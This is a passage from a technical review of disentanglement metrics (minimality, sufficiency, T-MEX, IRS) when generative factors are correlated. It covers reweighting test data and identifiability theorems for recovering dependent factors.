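Minimality and sufficiency behave as their inventors intended for the two mixed encoders. In the toy experiment with four factors, they were also the only metrics that gave every clean encoder a 1 and gave mixed encoders higher scores as dependence increased. Only the second criterion is disputed, since someone who wants the score to depend on the encoder alone would consider this increase a flaw.

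The fully mixed encoder's sufficiency score of 0.90 is troubling under either view. The score is high because the sum is the best code for both factors, and the sufficiency formula allows two factors to share a code. Minimality is only 0.42, so reporting both scores reveals the problem.

### Credit for borrowed information

The last row of the table is worse, because minimality does not reveal the failure. Both codes copy z₁, and the encoder stores nothing specific to z₂. With independent factors, sufficiency is 1 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, which averages 0.5. With 90% agreement, a copy of z₁ holds 0.53 bits of information about z₂, and the average rises to 0.77. Minimality is 1 in both cases, since each code copies only one factor. Average sufficiency therefore rises with the correlation, even though the encoder has lost a factor.

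Requiring a different code for each factor would not help, because the second copy holds the same 0.53 bits. Conditioning on the other factor would. The quantity

I(ẑ₂; z₂ | z₁) / H(z₂ | z₁)

is 0 if ẑ₂ copies z₁ and 1 if it copies z₂, at any correlation short of a perfect one. It would have to accompany minimality, since it is also 1 for the sum z₁ + z₂.

Minimality has a different problem. In a second toy experiment, Almudévar and Ortega added irrelevant variation to the codes, and only minimality fell. The size of the drop depends on how many bins the codes are divided into. Suppose a factor has five equally likely values and irrelevant variation spreads each value evenly over four bins, for 20 bins in total. Minimality is then log 5 / log 20 = 0.54. With 100 bins, each value would cover 20 of them, and minimality would be log 5 / log 100 = 0.35. Almudévar and Ortega confirm in their appendix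 that more bins make the score more sensitive to irrelevant variation. So a low minimality may reflect harmless variation in the codes, and scores based on different numbers of bins are not comparable.

### Do the scores track anything useful in trained models?

Almudévar and Ortega also trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, one for each combination of six network architectures and six training methods. They then made one, two or three pairs of factors dependent, or one factor dependent on all the others, and checked whether each metric ranked the encoders in the same order as a measure of usefulness.

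One measure was how accurately a random forest could predict a factor from a single code after training on 1,000 samples. With independent factors, sufficiency had the strongest rank correlation with this accuracy, and most other metrics also correlated reasonably well. As the factors became more dependent, the correlation for sufficiency did not change, while the correlations for the other metrics dropped sharply.

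This is weaker support than it looks, because the task is close to the definition of sufficiency. Both measure how much a single code reveals about a factor, including information that comes through a correlated factor. The result shows that sufficiency is a good guide to prediction on similar data, but not that it detects separation.

The evidence for minimality is better. Almudévar and Ortega compared it with an interventional score, which measures whether a code stays the same when other factors change. Minimality had a strong positive correlation with this score on all three datasets and at every level of dependence, whereas most other metrics had weak correlations, some of them negative. Apparently the rise of minimality with dependence barely changes how real encoders rank, so the dispute over that rise matters less for choosing a model. With 36 encoders, though, a rank correlation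 near zero has a standard error of about 0.17, so small differences between metrics mean little.

Binning makes the scores non-differentiable, so they are unsuitable as training objectives. It also becomes infeasible when a factor or its representation has many dimensions, because the number of bins grows exponentially.

### Testing each link separately

Yao and colleagues build conditioning into the metric itself. Their test-based measurement exclusivity score, or T-MEX, treats codes as measurements of hidden variables and checks which variables each code measures. It takes four steps:

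1. Write down the expected pattern V, with Vᵢⱼ = 1 if code ẑⱼ should depend on factor zᵢ and 0 if it should not.
2. For every pair, test the hypothesis that ẑⱼ is independent of zᵢ given all the other factors.
3. Record the results in a second table W, with a 1 wherever the test rejects independence.
4. Count the entries where V and W differ.

A score of 0 is best. With unlimited data, the clean encoder scores 0, the half-mixed encoder 1, and the fully mixed encoder 2. The encoder with two copies of z₁ also scores 2, because its second code depends on z₁ when it should not and does not depend on z₂ when it should. These scores do not change with the correlation as long as the factors remain distinct.

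The expected pattern need not have one code per factor. If a theorem guarantees only that one code isolates z₁ while a block of codes mixes z₂ and z₃, then V can allow that mixture. MCC or DCI-D would penalise the encoder for mixing z₂ and z₃, even though the theorem does not guarantee that they will be separated.

Because T-MEX relies on statistical tests, even a perfect encoder will not always get 0. Let α be the probability that a test wrongly reports a link and β the probability that it detects a real one. For N factors and M codes, Yao and colleagues prove that an encoder with the expected pattern has an average score of at most

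α(MN − |V|) + (1 − β)|V|

where |V| is the number of expected links. With one code, three factors and one expected link, perfectly powerful tests at α = 0.05 give at most 0.1. With ten codes and ten factors the bound is already 4.5, almost all of which could be false alarms. Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple testing when all the tests use the same samples. For 100 tests, that lowers the strictest threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005, which makes real links harder to detect.

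In their simulation with three hidden variables, they computed T-MEX on 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each. The fully trained encoder, which was supposed to capture only the first variable, averaged 0.12. That is six errors across the 50 datasets, about what the bound allows. An encoder trained for only 51 steps averaged 1.18. The corrupted encoder, with 0.2 times the second variable added and 0.1 times the third subtracted, scored 2 on every dataset.

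The test was demanding because the variables were strongly correlated. The simulation's equations imply that the first variable had correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 with the other two, which had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. T-MEX still detected both small leaks every time.

However, the corrupted encoder scored worse than the barely trained one, even though its code explained 94% of the variance in the first variable and the barely trained encoder's code explained only 67%. T-MEX counts leaks regardless of their size. Since no trained network removes every trace of the other factors, T-MEX would count every trace as an error if given enough data. T-MEX scores should therefore be reported with the sample size, and comparing two encoders requires samples of equal size.

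Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to 2,400 classifiers of ant behaviour. They wanted to estimate how exposure to a pathogen affected grooming, using 44 videos from a randomised trial. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 were more accurate on average and gave less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047 for the difference in bias).

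They call this a strong correlation, but a p-value from more than a thousand models does not establish that the difference is large. The 2,400 models also include ten random seeds for each configuration, so they are not really independent. Exposure was random, so it was related to grooming only through its effect on grooming. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about strongly dependent factors.

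Joshi and colleagues later included T-MEX in their comparison, apparently rescaled so that 1 is best. It stayed near 1 at every correlation for a perfect encoder of five or more factors. They found that it needs roughly 500 samples to be reliable, and they rate it as only partly invariant to correlation. None of the 62 papers they surveyed used T-MEX, which dates from 2025.

### Why the tests weaken as correlation grows

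Conditioning removes the information that factors share, and when they are strongly correlated, little else remains to test. Suppose a code for z₁ leaks a little of z₂ and also contains noise:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂ + noise

The factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the noise has variance s. Once z₁ is known, z₂ has a remaining variance of only 1 − ρ². In a regression on both factors with n samples, the estimated leak divided by its standard error is therefore about

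ε √(n(1 − ρ²) / s)

A test at the 5% level needs this ratio to be about 2. For ε = 0.1, s = 0.25 and 1,000 samples, the chances of detecting the leak are:

| Correlation | Expected ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 14% |

At ρ = 0.99, matching the power available with independent factors would take 50 times as many samples. The test still easily detects the code's dependence on its own factor, because that dependence is ten times as strong as the leak. A missed leak counts as a correct result, so T-MEX falls towards 0 even though the encoder mixes factors. This resembles the failure of MCC, except that more data can fix it. The bound from Yao and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only encoders that have the expected pattern.

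The simulation with 4,096 samples avoided this problem partly because its codes contained almost no noise. Joshi and colleagues used exact formulas, so their flat curve for a perfect encoder doesn't address the problem either.

If some factors completely determine others, more data does not help. In the circuit with temperature, resistance, current and voltage, any three of the quantities determine the fourth, so no code can depend further on the fourth once the other three are known. Apart from false positives, all 16 tests therefore find no link. Because four links should be there, a perfect encoder and an encoder that outputs noise both get a T-MEX of 4.

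The choice of conditional independence test also matters. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no such test can control false alarms for every continuous distribution and still have useful power, so every test relies on assumptions about how the variables are related. Yao and colleagues used linear regressions in their test, which suited their simulation because its hidden variables were linearly related. If the relationships were nonlinear, linear regressions could produce false alarms or miss real links.

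### When a factor's label is too coarse

Conditioning on a factor also assumes that its label captures everything the code should record about it. The label "walking" did not, because it hid the difference between strolling and brisk walking. Hu and Chen call such groups within a label modes, and they define a hidden correlation as

I(m; z₂ | z₁) > 0

where m is the mode. Their work is about training, but the problem carries over to evaluation. They prove that if two parts of a representation hold full information about the mode and about z₂, the parts cannot be independent given z₁. The most informative representation, in other words, must fail a test that conditions only on the label.

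Among the odd digits in their coloured-digit data, 90% of the threes have one colour and 90% of the nines have the other. Suppose a code depends only on the digit and identifies it perfectly. If threes and nines are equally common, the code still carries 0.53 bits of information about colour when the digit is known to be odd. T-MEX would therefore wrongly indicate that colour leaks into the code, and more data would make this error more certain.

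The other corrections do no better. If the even digits follow the same pattern, parity and colour are independent overall. DLIG is then 0.47 for this code, and minimality is 0.5 because the code holds 2 bits and only 1 of them concerns parity. A code that discarded the digit and kept only its parity would score perfectly on all three metrics. That may be desirable if only parity matters, but not if the lost detail would help with prediction.

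Conditioning on the digit itself brings the apparent leak back to zero, but this requires finer labels, which are usually unavailable. Hu and Chen use clusters in place of these labels during training. The clusters matched the true modes with 82% accuracy on the coloured digits and 74% on pictures of clothing, but only 26% on photographs of dogs, where the modes were breeds.

Clustering would be even riskier in evaluation, because the clusters would come from the representation under test. If an encoder mixed colour into its digit code, the clusters might separate red threes from green ones. Colour would then be constant within each cluster, and conditioning on the clusters would hide the mixing that the metric is supposed to detect.

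Hu and Chen compared methods by measuring mutual information and prediction error on test data without correlations. On the coloured digits, the earlier method of Funke and colleagues, which conditions only on the label, had lower mutual information than Hu and Chen's method (0.24 against 0.30). Lower mutual information normally suggests better separation, but the earlier method also had a higher prediction error (0.35 against 0.10), so it reduced dependence at least partly by discarding information.

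## Can the test data be decorrelated instead?

Researchers can keep the metric unchanged and evaluate the encoder on data whose factors vary independently. The encoder also stays the same, even if it learned from correlated data. When the two binary factors agreed 90% of the time, the clean encoder had a MIG of 0.47 and the fully mixed one 0.80. On independent test data, the clean encoder scores 1 and the mixed one 0, so the clean encoder correctly ranks higher.

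If a metric trains its own probe, the probe must be trained on the decorrelated data as well as tested on it. DCI-D, for example, depends only on the probe's weights. The noisy but modular codes that scored 0.19 at a correlation of 0.8 return to 1 if the probe is trained on decorrelated data, but stay at 0.19 if it is trained on the original data and only tested on the decorrelated data.

### Generating, balancing and reweighting

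When a program renders the images, it can render every combination of factor values, but eight factors with ten values each have 100 million combinations. Drawing each factor independently at random is enough for MIG, MCC or DCI, but not for a metric that needs many examples sharing nearly all their factor values. *Measuring Disentanglement* tested a metric that fixes seven of eight factors and lets one vary. With 20,000 examples and ten bins per factor, the metric scored a perfect encoder below 1 and pure noise above 0.

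A test set of photographs can only be balanced by discarding examples until every combination of factors is equally common. If two binary factors agree in 90% of 1,000 examples, with 50 examples in each of the two rare combinations, only 200 examples remain after balancing. Funke and colleagues subsampled their CelebA test sets in this way. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a balanced test set to check how well the part of a representation meant for the medical task predicts a confounder. An accuracy near 50% means that little information about the confounder has leaked into that part. This threshold only works on balanced data, because at 90% agreement even a part that encodes nothing but the task label predicts the confounder 90% of the time.

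Reweighting keeps all the examples but counts some more than others:

w(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁) p(z₂) / p(z₁, z₂)

In the example, each common combination has a probability of 0.45 and gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56. Each rare one has a probability of 0.05 and gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Each of the four combinations then carries a quarter of the total weight, and the metric uses weighted frequencies instead of ordinary ones.

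The cost is precision, because 100 of the 1,000 examples now carry half the weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

A weighted average over these 1,000 examples is about as precise as a plain average over 360 examples with independent factors, if the quantity being averaged varies equally within every combination. That is still better than the 200 examples left after balancing.

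For two balanced binary factors with correlation ρ, reweighting n examples to remove the correlation leaves an effective sample size of n(1 − ρ²). The power of the conditional tests in the previous section depends on the same expression, so reweighting does not avoid the loss of power caused by strong correlation. When the factors agree in 99% of examples, 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 40 uncorrelated ones. The reductions multiply across separate correlated pairs, so if three pairs each agree 90% of the time, 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 47.

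Continuous factors are harder still to decorrelate. For two normal factors with correlation ρ, the effective share of a large sample is √(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²), which is 55% at ρ = 0.45. At correlations of 0.5 or more, the weights have infinite variance, and a few extreme examples dominate any average. Height and footprint length have a correlation of 0.79, well above that threshold. Binning the values or capping the weights keeps the variance finite but leaves some of the dependence.

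Two decorrelated test sets can also give different scores, because balancing makes every value equally common while reweighting keeps each value's original frequency. The fully mixed encoder has a MIG of 0.22 when two independent attributes are each present in 10% of examples, but 0 when each is present in half.

### When a combination never occurs

The weight for a missing combination has a zero in the denominator, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples. The second picture collection from the first section had 50% small red objects, 25% large red, 25% large blue and no small blue ones. The formula gives the three existing combinations weights of 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5, which only lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.35. The only way to make size and colour independent here is to drop all the small objects or all the blue ones, which leaves one of the factors constant.

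The average weight is a better check for missing combinations than the effective sample size. It is 1 if every combination is present and 0.875 here. The effective sample size is misleading because it is about 845 per 1,000 examples, well above the 360 for the collection that reweighting can fix.

Even rendered data may lack some combinations of factors. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2021) introduced CANDLE, a set of realistic rendered images of objects against photographed backgrounds. Some indoor scenes have no room for large objects, so those combinations are absent.

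### Changing one factor at a time

The remaining option is to change one factor in an example and measure how much its codes change. For a given example, this measurement does not depend on the correlation in the test data. The method does not require every combination of factor values, but someone must be able to produce the changed example. A renderer can do this for images, and people can write matched pairs for text.

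Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a metric, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*. It measures how far a code can move while the factor it should represent stays fixed. They write do(zᵢ = a) for setting a factor to the value a from outside, as opposed to selecting examples that already have that value. For example, selecting yellow fruit yields mostly bananas, while painting fruit yellow doesn't change its shape.

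For a code ẑⱼ and a factor zᵢ, with z₋ᵢ standing for all the other factors, the calculation has four steps:

1. Set zᵢ = a, and find the code's average, E[ẑⱼ | do(zᵢ = a)].
2. Also set the other factors to some values b, and find how far the average moves: |E[ẑⱼ | do(zᵢ = a)] − E[ẑⱼ | do(zᵢ = a, z₋ᵢ = b)]|.
3. Take the largest such movement over all b, then average it over the values a, weighted by how often they occur. Call the result M.
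4. Divide by M₀, the largest distance between the code's overall average and its value at any setting of the factors: IRS = 1 − M / M₀.

Each code's score is its highest IRS across the factors. The overall score averages these, giving more weight to codes with a larger M₀.

With the two binary factors, the code z₁ doesn't change while the factor z₁ is fixed, so its IRS is 1. For the sum z₁ + z₂, fixing z₁ at 0 gives an average of 0.5, and setting z₂ moves the code to 0 or 1, each 0.5 away from that average. The distance is also 0.5 when z₁ is fixed at 1, so M is 0.5. The sum averages 1 overall and ranges from 0 to 2, so M₀ is 1 and the IRS is 0.5. The difference z₁ − z₂ also gets 0.5. The clean encoder scores 1, the half-mixed one 0.67 and the fully mixed one 0.5, whether the factors are independent or agree 90% of the time.

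IRS changes with the correlation between factors for some encoders, because M₀ uses the code's average in the observed data. For example, a code that outputs the product z₁z₂ has an IRS of 0.67 when the factors are independent and 0.55 when they agree in 90% of the data.

### Estimating interventions from ordinary data

Nobody has to intervene if the data contain enough combinations. Suter and colleagues assume that the factors may share causes but do not cause one another. For instance, a 3D printer may print some shapes only in certain colours, which makes shape and colour dependent although neither affects the other. Under that assumption, one can estimate the effect of setting some factors by averaging over the rest as they occur in the whole dataset. Each example with the required values gets the weight

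1 / (N × p(values of the set factors | values of the remaining factors))

where N is the number of examples. With two factors, this is the earlier reweighting applied within each value of z₁.

Suppose we want the average of z₁ + z₂ after setting z₁ to 0. Of 1,000 examples, 450 have (z₁, z₂) = (0, 0) and 50 have (0, 1). The unweighted average over these 500 is 0.1, so the code would appear to move by 0.9 when z₂ becomes 1, and its IRS would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct average of 0.5.

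The computation takes time proportional to the number of examples, but the data needed grow exponentially with the number of factors. Suter and colleagues report that the method usually works well when fixing or changing up to three factors. Continuous factors must be divided into bins, and even a perfect code moves a little within each bin, so it scores only 0.9 with ten equal bins and an evenly spread factor.

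IRS also searches for the largest movement only among combinations in the dataset. Suppose a code adds size and colour, each written as 0 or 1. In the collection without small blue objects, its IRS for size is 0.7. It would be 0.4 if all four combinations occurred and the shares of each size and colour stayed the same. Missing combinations can therefore make IRS understate mixing too.

### What IRS detects that MIG and DCI miss

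MIG and DCI give little weight to rare events, while IRS is based on the worst case. Suppose a code follows a factor with 11 equally likely values, 0 to 10, but jumps by 3 whenever a second factor takes one particular value out of 100. A second code records the second factor perfectly. MIG is 0.99, and DCI-D with a linear probe is above 0.9, because the jump affects only 1% of examples. The first code's IRS is 0.63. A penalty this large for a 1% failure is probably right for a robot arm but may not be for a photo search.

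Several small influences can also add up. Suter and colleagues compared IRS with DCI's feature importances and with the mutual information score of Ridgeway and Mozer, though not with MIG. Among 50 codes from five VAEs, one followed an object's scale almost linearly. It ranked in the top 18% by importance and the top 33% by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by IRS. Changing the object's position or orientation could shift this code considerably, but these effects were too noisy and too spread out over the factors to show up when the code was compared with one factor at a time.

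The scores also ranked whole models differently. β-TCVAE ranked first by IRS (0.72) and last by DCI-D (0.16). It had the lowest informativeness of the five models, so its high IRS doesn't make it the best representation.

IRS does not measure what the codes leave out. An encoder whose two codes both copy z₁ scores 1, even though it discards z₂. Reddy and colleagues object that IRS does not rule out a single code holding two strongly correlated factors, and that models with very little training can get good scores while reconstructing images badly. They propose another score, unconfoundedness, which is 1 minus the average overlap between the sets of codes belonging to each factor. If size uses codes 1 and 2 and colour uses codes 2 and 3, they share one of three codes, so the score is 0.67.

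Noise also lowers IRS. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, IRS fell steadily as noise increased, even though every code still followed a single factor. IRS is defined by comparing averages, which should cancel noise. But with eight factors split into ten bins each, hardly any combination of bins appears twice, so each average was presumably taken over a single noisy code. IRS therefore works best alongside an informativeness score. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) includes both among the four metrics it uses to rank models.

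### Rare combinations may be unfamiliar to the encoder

If an encoder was trained mostly on photographs of cows on grass, odd codes for pictures of cows on sand may only mean that it handles unfamiliar images badly. Reweighting amplifies this problem because, in the 90% example, each rare picture counts nine times as much as a common one.

A model can generalise well despite correlated training data. The mixed model that Träuble and colleagues inspected gave sensible codes to combinations that practically never occurred in its training data. Funke and colleagues argue that a model which cannot predict one factor at certain values of another has not disentangled the two. That seems right for anyone who needs the codes to work in such cases, because the reason for the failure makes no difference to them. The reason matters more to someone trying to repair the encoder.

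Small changes to a factor can help tell the two explanations apart. A code equal to z₁ + 0.5z₂ moves by half of any change in z₂, however small, so the mixing can be detected with pictures close to the familiar ones. If a code moves only when the change in z₂ is large, poor generalisation is the more likely cause. This test doesn't work for categories such as grass and sand, which can't be changed by small amounts.

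### Some factors cannot change alone

In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, nobody can raise the voltage while holding current and resistance fixed. A test that varied temperature, current, resistance and voltage independently would need readings that no real circuit could produce, and a low score on it would mean little. It still makes sense to decorrelate temperature and current and let them determine resistance and voltage.

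*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) leaves IRS out for similar reasons on images of a pendulum, where the pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine its shadow. The paper argues that changing a cause must change the representation of its effect, so IRS would give a model a lower score for learning the physics. This isn't quite right, because IRS holds the represented factor fixed. A clean code for shadow length would stay the same if the light moved but the shadow kept its length. The real difficulties are that such an image is physically impossible and that the formula for estimating IRS assumes factors do not cause one another. The paper does use IRS on CANDLE, where the factors share causes but do not affect each other.

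Height and foot length are a milder case. Experimenters can't change a person's foot length, but some short people have long feet, so a large enough dataset can be balanced to remove the correlation. Datasets can also be balanced for a protected attribute such as sex. This shows whether a code for another factor also varies with sex across people, but not what would happen if one person's sex changed.

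### Unmeasured factors stay correlated

Balancing removes dependence only among labelled factors. Suppose a code responds to z₁ and to an unlabelled factor u that usually matches z₂. After z₁ and z₂ are balanced, the code still carries information about z₂, so the metric will show a leak from z₂ even though the encoder responds to u rather than z₂.

Balancing can also change the mix of unlabelled factors. Suppose one hospital supplies 20% of the common examples but 80% of the rare ones, so that its share of the data rises from 26% to 50% after reweighting. A code that is sensitive to that hospital's scanner will then look worse, and one that works unusually well on the hospital's images will look better.

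Labels that are too coarse cause the same problem. In Hu and Chen's coloured digits, parity and colour can be independent even though colour is correlated with which odd digit appears. The reweighting formula then gives every example a weight of 1, so that correlation remains.

IRS also has a problem with unmeasured factors. It counts any change in a code as a response to the measured factors, unless there are enough examples to average out the effect of the unmeasured ones. *Measuring Disentanglement* tested a perfect representation of eight factors and found that its IRS score fell as fewer of them were measured. MIG, SAP and DCI did not have this problem.

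### Natural and decorrelated data answer different questions

A score on natural data measures how well the codes work in the population the data came from, including any benefit from correlations between the factors. Testing on decorrelated data shows whether the encoder still keeps the factors apart when they are no longer correlated.

For the half-mixed encoder, the natural and decorrelated scores are the 95% and 75% accuracies from the previous section for predicting z₂ from the code z₁ + z₂. The natural score is relevant for a product that will stay in the same population, and the decorrelated score is more relevant if the population may change.

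But a reversed correlation can reduce accuracy more than independence does. If the factors disagreed 90% of the time, the same predictions would be right only 55% of the time. Funke and colleagues therefore also tested on data with the correlation reversed, which is a sensible addition whenever a reversal is plausible.

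## When can dependent factors be recovered at all?

A learner can recover dependent factors, but only with additional information or assumptions. A single unlabelled dataset can't identify the true factors on its own, even when they are independent. Every positive result therefore adds something, such as groups, interventions, several views of the same scene, time order, or a restriction on how the factors produce the observations. These results are identifiability theorems, which guarantee that any model that perfectly fits the data will recover the true factors up to stated changes. Most assume unlimited data and that each observation determines its factors.

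Strong correlation alone does not prevent recovery. The more common requirement, with some variation, is that any value of one factor can occur with any value of the others, which rules out the electrical circuit.

### Groups within which the factors are independent

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large groups, and within each group two factors are independent and have variance 1. Both factors have a mean of +2 in one group and −2 in the other. Over the whole dataset, each factor has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and their covariance is 4, so they correlate at 0.8 even though they are independent within each group.

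Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built a theorem and a training method, iVAE, on this kind of structure. The learner must observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index, and the factors must be independent given u. Where an ordinary VAE has one independent prior for all the data, an iVAE has a different one for each value of u:

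log p(zᵢ | u) = log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(u) + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)

Here Q does not depend on u, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and u changes the distribution only through k statistics T of each factor. If only the mean of a normal factor changes, k is 1 and the statistic is z. If its mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z².

The theorem requires dk + 1 groups for d factors. For two factors, this means three groups if only the means change and five if the variances change too. The groups must also differ in enough directions. The two groups above differ only in the sum of the factors, while the difference z₁ − z₂ has the same distribution in both. A third group with means of +2 and −2 would fix this, but one with both means at 0 would not.

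The proof compares the log density of the same observation in two groups. The terms for Q and for how the generating process stretches space are the same in both groups, so they cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the statistics T, and it must equal the corresponding sum for the learned codes. With dk such comparisons, one can solve for the statistics:

T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c

where A is an invertible matrix. The learner therefore recovers the statistics up to a linear mixture.

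Whether A can be reduced to a reordering depends on what changes between groups. If the factors are normal and only their means change, A can't be reduced this way, because the factors' rescaled sum and difference fit every group equally well. If both the means and variances change, the factors can be separated, by the theorem. For normal factors, each code is then a scaled and shifted copy of one factor, because ẑ and ẑ² must both be combinations of z and z².

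If only the variances change across groups, three groups are enough to separate two factors. But any overall correlation in this model comes from differences in the means, so when the means stay fixed, the factors are dependent but uncorrelated.

In simulations with five factors and 40 groups of 1,000 samples, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, and three ordinary types of VAE did much worse. This is weak evidence that iVAE can recover correlated factors, because Khemakhem and colleagues drew each factor's group parameters independently, which leaves little overall correlation. They also withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

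These conditions are hard to meet. In the footprint data, sex is an obvious auxiliary variable, but it provides only two groups and the theorem needs five. Height and footprint length also still correlate at about 0.5 within each sex.

Some newer theorems drop the independence condition. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes a 2026 result for factors that influence one another within each group. The factors can be recovered up to order and scale if the influences are linear with Gaussian noise, their strengths vary enough between groups, and there is a reference condition in which the influences vanish. The last requirement, however, comes close to assuming that the factors are independent in one group.

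### Interventions on the factors

Another family of theorems assumes that the factors form a causal model, in which each factor depends on its direct causes and its own noise. An intervention changes how one factor arises. A perfect (or hard) intervention removes all influence of the factor's causes, while a soft (or imperfect) one may leave some. The learner gets one dataset per intervention and usually isn't told which factor the intervention targeted.

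von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, put almost no restriction on the form of the causal model or the generating process. For two factors, they need one dataset without interventions and one with a perfect intervention on each factor.

Suppose z₁ influences z₂, and an intervention changes the distribution of z₁ from p₁ to p̃₁. The density of each image x then changes by

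p̃(x) / p(x) = p̃₁(z₁) / p₁(z₁)

because everything else cancels. The ratio depends only on z₁, so it reveals z₁ if it always rises or always falls with it. For a normal factor with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the ratio is simply z₁ − ½.

The second factor needs a different argument because its ratio, p̃₂(z₂) / p₂(z₂ | z₁), involves both factors. A perfect intervention on z₂ makes z₂ independent of z₁. In that dataset, the code for z₂ must therefore have the same distribution at every value of z₁, which is impossible if some of z₁ is mixed into the code.

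The learner recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no learner can do better from interventional data alone. The theorem also assumes that causal influences do not cancel by chance, and that assigning the interventions to the wrong factors does not happen to fit the data.

For more than two factors, the theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each factor, so ten factors require 20 datasets. The learner must also know which datasets form a pair. Both interventions cut the factor off from its causes, so the ratio between the two datasets' probability densities depends on that factor alone. Pairs may not always be necessary, since a simulation with three factors and a known causal order worked reasonably well with one intervention per factor.

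Stronger assumptions about the form of the model reduce the amount of data needed:

- If the observations are a linear mixture of the factors, one perfect intervention per factor is enough to recover them up to order and scale, according to *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024).
- If the causal model is linear with normal noise, the mixing can be nonlinear. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) covers this case. The log densities of two datasets then differ by a quadratic function of the factors, and the proof uses this to show that the learned codes must be linear in the factors.

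Even with a linear causal model, recovering the factors requires at least one intervention per factor in the worst case, as *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) notes. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that recovery can fail if one of these interventions is missing.

### What soft interventions leave mixed

Suppose z₂ = z₁ + u₂, where u₂ is noise, and an intervention changes only the distribution of u₂. A model with the codes z₁ and u₂ fits every dataset as well as one with z₁ and z₂, even though u₂ = z₂ − z₁ mixes the two factors. For example, if height influenced foot length, and interventions changed only the part of foot length that height does not explain, a model could encode either foot length or foot length relative to height and fit the data equally well.

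This example counts as a soft intervention under some definitions but not others. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) requires a soft intervention to change every coefficient that links the factor to its causes, which rules the example out.

Soft interventions still allow partial recovery. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* proves that, with linear mixing and one soft intervention per factor, each factor can be recovered up to mixing with its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes). The proof uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. An intervention changes the score only along the affected factor and its direct causes, so mixed codes would usually spread the change over more directions than that.

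If the causal model is sufficiently nonlinear, the code for a factor can contain information only about that factor and its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the factor that also directly affect everything it affects. For example, if temperature influences resistance and resistance influences nothing, temperature is a surrounding parent of resistance. The code for resistance may then also depend on temperature, but the code for temperature depends only on temperature. If resistance also influences a third factor that temperature does not directly affect, the code for resistance depends only on resistance.

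*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves the same grade of recovery without single-factor interventions. Its datasets can differ in more general ways, and the mixing can be nonlinear, but each factor must equal a function of its causes plus independent noise. The theorem also recovers the whole causal graph, even when some of the codes remain mixed.

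### Views that share factors

Pairs of images that differ in one factor worked well in the experiments of Träuble and colleagues, but they require producing the same scene twice. Multi-view methods loosen this requirement by using several kinds of measurement of the same event, each depending on some of the factors. A camera and a colour sensor, for instance, might both respond to the colour of a lamp, while only the camera responds to a filter in front of it.

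*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a 2024 multi-view theorem that allows almost any smooth dependence among the factors. It assumes that each view determines the factors it depends on. Training gives each view an encoder and requires the encoders to produce the same code. Information found in only one view would make the codes differ, so they can hold only what the views share. Training also requires the codes to retain as much information as possible, which keeps them from omitting part of what is shared.

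The guarantee covers the shared factors as a block, up to an invertible function of the block. If two views share height and foot length, the codes may mix them in any invertible way. A factor is separated from the others only if it is the only one shared by some set of views. With three factors, views of (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₁, z₃) would be enough to separate all three, because each pair of views shares exactly one factor.

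### Time order and sparse links

In a time series, the past can serve as the auxiliary variable if the factors are independent given their earlier values. This condition fails when factors affect each other within a single time step. In a video of someone walking, for example, the knee and hip move together in every frame.

Earlier theorems handled such instantaneous links by requiring interventions, or prior knowledge of which measurements belong to which factor. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, require sparse links instead. Their proof uses the fact that if two variables are independent given all the others, the log density satisfies

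∂² log p(z) / ∂zᵢ ∂zⱼ = 0

Different values of the past give different versions of this equation. In the simplest case, the theorem requires 2d + e sufficiently different versions, where e is the number of links between factors. Three factors in a chain have two links, so they require eight versions. Together, the equations imply that a true factor cannot depend on two learned codes that are not linked to each other, which limits mixing to linked factors.

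Choosing the model with the fewest links removes the remaining mixing if the true links are sparse enough. The method fails when factor B is linked to A and to everything else A is linked to, because a code for A can then include some of B without adding a link. Two linked joints in a single frame have this problem. Including the previous and next frames solves it, because each joint is linked to its own position in those frames but not to the other joint's. The theorem would not apply if every factor directly affected every other.

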